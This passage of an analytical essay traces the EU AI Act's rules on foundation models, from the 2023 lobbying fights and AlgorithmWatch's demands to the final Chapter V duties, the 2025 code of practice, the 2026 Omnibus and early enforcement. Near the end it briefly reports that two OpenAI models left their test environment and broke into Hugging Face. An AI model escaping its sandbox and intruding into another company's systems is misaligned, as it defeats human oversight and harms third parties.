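That depends on what the law counted as reasonable. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to spell this out. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed "know your customer" checks, in which a provider records what its business customers intend to do with the system, regularly checks whether they keep to it, and restricts or withdraws access if it finds a risk. They thought large providers could manage this because the checks would probably cover only select customers. Bas reported that some leading laboratories already kept the inputs and outputs of their hosted models for 30 to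 90 days to look for misuse. So detection is feasible where the provider runs the model itself. AlgorithmWatch's scepticism is more justified for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see what people do with them.

All of them agreed that binding rules were needed. Brakel and Uuk wrote that trusting companies "to self-police" would not protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they wanted outside bodies to assess providers. Bas wanted independent experts to evaluate frontier models. He also proposed joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full damages from any of the responsible companies. This was very similar to AlgorithmWatch's September demand that people be able to enforce their rights against any firm in the value chain.

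AlgorithmWatch wanted duties for deployers and for the providers of all foundation models, whereas Bas would have placed the heaviest duties on the few developers of frontier models and was willing to exempt smaller open-source models. Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), also wanted to limit strict rules to the strongest models. In an interview with Table.Media on 24 November, he argued that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe.

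The Future of Life Institute shared some views with each side. Brakel and Uuk worried about chemical, biological and cyber weapons, but they wanted the obligations to cover all general-purpose AI systems, as AlgorithmWatch did. This was partly because, if the Act put heavier burdens on foundation models than on other general-purpose systems, a provider might temporarily stop European firms from building on its system to stay in the lighter category. Unlike AlgorithmWatch, they assigned most of the responsibility to the companies that built the general-purpose systems, which have the money and knowledge to comply.

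### Present harms

Finally, AlgorithmWatch objected that the Spanish text postponed the duty to monitor systemic risks until models had become even more powerful. It argued that this diverted attention from existing problems: the unchecked use of personal data, the reinforcement of inequality, the exploitation of data workers and the effects on the environment.

The claim about postponement is only partly convincing. A definition based on performance "well above the average" would have covered the leading models of the day, so nobody needed to wait for stronger ones. Leaving the definition to the Commission, as the Council wanted, would have caused a delay. The objection is stronger as a point about coverage, because the basic duties for providers outside the top category would have done little for data workers or people who suffer discrimination.

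Industry answered that other laws already dealt with many of these problems. The German AI Association cited copyright and medical devices as examples and warned that overlapping rules would cause duplication and inconsistent enforcement. The authorities that enforce the EU's strict data protection law in Germany opposed removing foundation models from the AI Act. Although that law makes industry's argument look plausible for personal data too, the authorities evidently did not think their own powers made rules for these models unnecessary.

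### Rights and innovation

AlgorithmWatch called the supposed contradiction between innovation and protecting rights and democracy "a false dilemma", saying there were good proposals for reconciling them. It gave no evidence about companies to support this.

Brakel and Uuk had argued in July that Europe's position would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation. They wrote that London had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the entire United Kingdom. They also cited commercial aviation, a heavily regulated industry in which the risk of dying fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. Given the comparison of resources, regulation was plausibly not Europe's main handicap. The aviation figures are less helpful because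 they come from an established industry, and the fear in 2023 was about start-ups.

The members of the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, were divided. Those that developed foundation models feared prohibitive costs and the disclosure of trade secrets. Those that used other companies' models, often small firms, feared liability for faults they could not assess if the developer documented the model poorly. The association expected this risk to slow the adoption of AI, and thought it might also strengthen developers rich enough to promise customers compensation for legal claims. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, but it therefore also supported a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for foundation model developers.

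This supports AlgorithmWatch's case for firms that build on foundation models, since duties on developers would have made it easier for those firms to innovate. Small developers did face the dilemma, and AlgorithmWatch's plan would have made it worse than Spain's plan would have, because a duty to assess every foundation model costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. Bas had recommended tiers partly to ease the burden on smaller providers. AlgorithmWatch accepted that there were good arguments for differentiating by level of impact, but it rejected the proposed criteria and did not explain how its own approach would treat a company like Mistral.

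Mistral, the German AI Association and AlgorithmWatch, opponents in 2023, all signed Mozilla's November 2025 open letter, *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*. They share an interest in open-source AI but may still disagree about developers' duties.

### Other appeals against the proposal

Many others objected to the proposal, mostly separately from AlgorithmWatch. Amnesty International, its partner in the September letter to the two German ministers, issued a statement by its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, with no co-signatories. In wording very close to AlgorithmWatch's, she called "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years to evade binding rules. But much of her statement, like most of the joint letter, was about surveillance, policing, welfare and borders.

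On 26 November Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini of the AI4People Institute wrote to Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) describes the co-signatories as leading members of the institute's network, so AlgorithmWatch was probably not among them. AI4People defended Parliament's position on foundation models and called self-regulation "ridiculous". It also reported that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, favoured regulating the models. AI4People thought the three governments were serving non-European interests, while AlgorithmWatch suspected them of protecting European companies. Both could be true, because an exemption for Mistral would have exempted OpenAI as well.

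In *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Davies reports a letter from Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy. It has the same date and addressees, and is very likely the same letter. She also describes a YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and over 80 per cent wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage, rather than the smaller firms that distribute or use them. Control AI was campaigning on the issue, and few respondents can have known the details of the dispute, so the poll is better evidence of a general attitude than of support for any particular text.

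A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November. According to Bareis, they warned that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models. He does not name the signatories, so it is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch signed. In *Help against watering down the AI act!*, Bareis also asked other researchers to sign a petition on foundation-models.eu, which may have been the same text. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports an open letter, which may also be the same one, from scientists including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were disappointed that Germany and France wanted rules only for applications. Computable adds that smaller countries such as the Netherlands saw inherent risks in the models and wanted proportionate obligations for their providers, so the three governments did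 not speak for the whole Council.

The conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities opposed self-regulation in a joint statement, which Table.Media reported on 30 November. AlgorithmWatch could not have signed the statement, because the conference consists of public authorities. The authorities argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle both citizens and companies, according to Table.Media's *German data protection authorities call for regulation of basic model*. The three governments had cited legal certainty as a reason for self-regulation.

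Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 authors' and translators' associations with 16,500 members, expressed its dismay at Germany's new position to Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. Meyer attributes the creative sector's opposition largely to its wish to know which works developers had used as training data.

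## The final rules on general-purpose AI compared with the demands

On 19 November 2023, the day after the non-paper, the Commission circulated a compromise text. It kept the tiers that France, Germany and Italy had rejected, but applied them to general-purpose AI. It also introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The final Act has much the same structure, with binding duties for both tiers.

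### From the deal to the member states' vote

Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 8 December. Five days later Franziska Brantner, parliamentary state secretary in the German economy ministry, told the digital committee that the rules agreed for foundation models were very close to Germany's proposal. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), she said Germany had never wanted to exempt these models from the law and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones.

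That is a generous account of the non-paper, which covered every foundation model, including OpenAI's. The account better fits the lower tier of the final Act, since the duties there mostly concern documentation and providers can use a code to show that they comply. Thomas Jarzombek of the conservative opposition thought even this would bury foundation models in bureaucracy.

The same minutes partly support AlgorithmWatch's charge that the German government was prepared to let the Act fail. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD reminded Brantner that, before the final negotiations, digital minister Volker Wissing had called a possible failure less dramatic because what mattered was getting the Act right. Brantner replied that Wissing was absolutely right and that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad result. The government had evidently accepted the risk of failure, but that is different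 from wanting the Act to fail.

Wissing told the committee that afternoon that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market and would examine the written text before judging it. The ministries did not yet officially have the full text. His resistance lasted until 30 January 2024, when the German government announced that it would approve the Act. All 27 member states backed it on 2 February. Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

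### What the Act requires of model providers

Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) applies to the models themselves, whatever anyone later uses them for. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must:

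- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) or national authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

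Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), the exemption requires a licence that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption ends if the model presents systemic risk.

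Article 51 sets out which models belong to that upper tier. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission says this figure is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far. Providers can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of business and private users, and it can change the threshold.

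Under Article 55, providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice. A provider may show that it meets its duties by following a code or by other adequate means. The duties still apply if it does neither. This is the main legal difference from the non-paper, under which codes would have replaced duties in the Act. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

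### A model on each side of the threshold

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate which tier it falls into:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The rule suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Meta has published the necessary figures for its Llama 3.1 models:

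- **70 billion parameters, about 15 trillion tokens:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. This is below the threshold.
- **405 billion parameters, about 15.6 trillion tokens:** 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is almost four times the threshold.

Unless the Commission designates the smaller model, Meta does not have to assess its systemic risks or report incidents involving it. Meta would have had to do more under the 10²⁴ threshold that Bas had proposed. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) also wanted 10²⁴, because he thought models such as GPT-3.5 already showed systemic risks. He called the minimum standards for the lower tier "extremely toothless".

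Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties noted that only GPT-4 was above the threshold for the upper tier at the time of the deal, although Google had not disclosed the figure for Gemini, according to the European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

Hacker also cited an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would cost about 1 per cent of a model's total development costs, even for models trained with around 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The Future Society had campaigned for rules, which is a reason for some caution about its estimate. But if it is roughly right, the Act could have placed heavier duties on companies like Mistral without making their models unaffordable.

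### A provider that publishes nothing

Suppose a company releases a model below the threshold, without an open-source licence, and publishes no documentation at all.

Under the non-paper, the company would have broken its commitment to publish a model card. Others could have reported the suspected breach, which should have made it public, but the company would have faced no fine at first. Sanctions could have followed only after repeated reports of uncorrected breaches, and only if legislators had created a sanction system by then.

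The company has breached Article 53 of the Act because it has not published a training summary. If it has also given its business customers no information, it has committed a second breach. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so it would be 60 million euros if the company's turnover is 2 billion, and 15 million if its turnover is 100 million. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

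Yet the company does not have to publish its technical documentation, and authorities that obtain it must keep it confidential. The three governments had wanted a public model card with the results of bias studies and red-teaming. In this one respect, the public would have learned more under the non-paper than under the Act, provided companies had complied.

### AlgorithmWatch's demands and the result

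The table compares the Act with AlgorithmWatch's main 2023 demands. "Partly met" means the Act contains a weaker version of the demand, or one that covers only some providers.

| Demand | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers, with sanctions | Met | Articles 53, 55 and 101 |
| A definition that does not depend on the provider's intentions | Met | Article 3(63): what matters is the range of tasks the model can perform |
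| Impact assessments by providers of all foundation models | Partly met | Article 55: systemic risks only, upper tier only; assessments under Article 27 fall on deployers |
| Criteria based on impact on society | Partly met | Article 51 and Annex XIII: a presumption based on compute, but the Commission can consider reach |
| Shared responsibility along the value chain | Partly met | Articles 25 and 53(1)(b): duties to inform and cooperate |
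| No escape through disclaimers | Partly met | Chapter V applies regardless; Article 25(2) still lets a system's provider rule out high-risk uses |
| Transparency about energy use | Partly met | Article 53 and Annex XI: documentation for authorities, not for the public |
| Independent audits | Partly met | Article 92: the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts; no regular outside audit |
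| Rights against any company in the value chain | Partly met | Articles 85 and 86: complaints, and explanations from deployers of high-risk systems |
| Open-source privileges only with open training data | Partly met | Article 53(2): open weights are enough |
| A role for civil society in codes | Partly met | Article 56(3): it "may support the process" |
| Access to data for researchers | Unmet | No equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act |
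| Protection of data workers | Unmet | No provision in Chapter V |

The demand for impact assessments is the hardest to classify. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so OpenAI has to consider whether a top-tier model could cause large-scale discrimination. Developers of smaller models have no such duty. If a state school uses ChatGPT to grade its pupils, the school has to assess the effect on their rights, while OpenAI only has to look for risks large enough to count as systemic. AlgorithmWatch wanted both the school and OpenAI to examine the ordinary harms within their control.

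In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), AlgorithmWatch and eight partners, including EDRi and Amnesty International, complained that under the deployer's assessment, deployers must list risks but have no explicit duty to prevent them. They added that, at the last stage, negotiators had removed the requirement to involve affected people and civil society.

They were arguably too pessimistic in writing that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints with national authorities, since Article 85 gives that right to any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement. Their criticism that organisations have no right to represent an affected person is stronger. A complaint also does not let that person claim damages from the developer, which was the point of AlgorithmWatch's original demand.

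The developer of a model cannot use a disclaimer in its terms of use to avoid Article 53. Under Article 25(2), when another firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help that firm comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in this way. Such a statement is close to the boilerplate that AlgorithmWatch warned about in April 2023, but it now removes only the duty to cooperate.

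### AlgorithmWatch's verdict

In *AI Act deal*, AlgorithmWatch's press release on the December deal, Matthias Spielkamp welcomed the fact that large general-purpose systems were "not merely left to self-regulation" and that developers would have to mitigate systemic risks and make their energy use transparent. But he said AlgorithmWatch had wanted much more, including protection for data workers, stronger rights for individuals and accountability across the value chain. He feared that others would now present the rules as a compromise when they were "clearly rather minimal".

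His description is fair for the lower tier but understates the upper one, where providers face duties that the non-paper did not contain. His welcome of the energy rules turned out to be too generous, because the final text requires only documentation that authorities can request. The joint analysis of April 2024 called energy reporting a crucial first step but noted that it leaves out water and minerals.

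On the day of the member states' vote, AlgorithmWatch reported in *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024) that France and Germany had still been arguing that the rules on general-purpose AI were too restrictive, but it expected both to give way. Angela Müller criticised the "disproportionate influence" of national governments and law enforcement lobbies on the final text. As in the coalition letters of 2023, most of AlgorithmWatch's criticism in these months concerned surveillance, policing and migration. The April analysis discusses general-purpose models only in connection with energy.

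### The code of practice of 2025

The Commission published the code for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and the duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August. Providers of models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

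Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that AlgorithmWatch suspected the governments of protecting in 2023. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Independent experts drafted the code, and about a thousand stakeholders contributed, including civil society organisations. This was a clear improvement on the developers' forum in Spain's 2023 draft, which AlgorithmWatch had criticised for excluding almost everyone else. Civil society still had a weaker position than providers. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while other groups may only support the process. The drafters also held separate workshops with providers.

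The safety chapter also partly meets the demands for audits and access. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But signing is voluntary, and the commitment does not give researchers a legal right to data.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In Chapter V, it changed only Article 56(6), and it left the duties and fines for general-purpose AI as they were. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU, a power that Hacker had praised in 2023. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal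 effect and create no presumption of conformity, so a provider that signs one can still be in breach.

The Omnibus affects AlgorithmWatch's other demands more. For the sensitive areas listed in the Act, it postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, including the deployers' impact assessments. AlgorithmWatch had celebrated these assessments most in 2023, and they will now start more than two years after the duties on model developers. The new Article 25(2) kept the exception for disclaimers, but specifies that a provider who has to cooperate must disclose known limitations and failure modes, and makes breaches punishable by fines.

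The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to check models from dozens of companies, some of which employ far more safety researchers.

An incident in July had already exposed a weakness. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. It is unclear whether the break-in was a serious incident under the Act, but AI supervisors would want to hear about such an event directly. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers,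 and for downstream firms that think a model provider has broken its duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of requests on safety and another on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed away from voluntary talks. Some providers therefore do publish no training summary, and the AI Office began asking about this within weeks.

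Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had apparently not done any of these, and no fine under Article 101 had become public.
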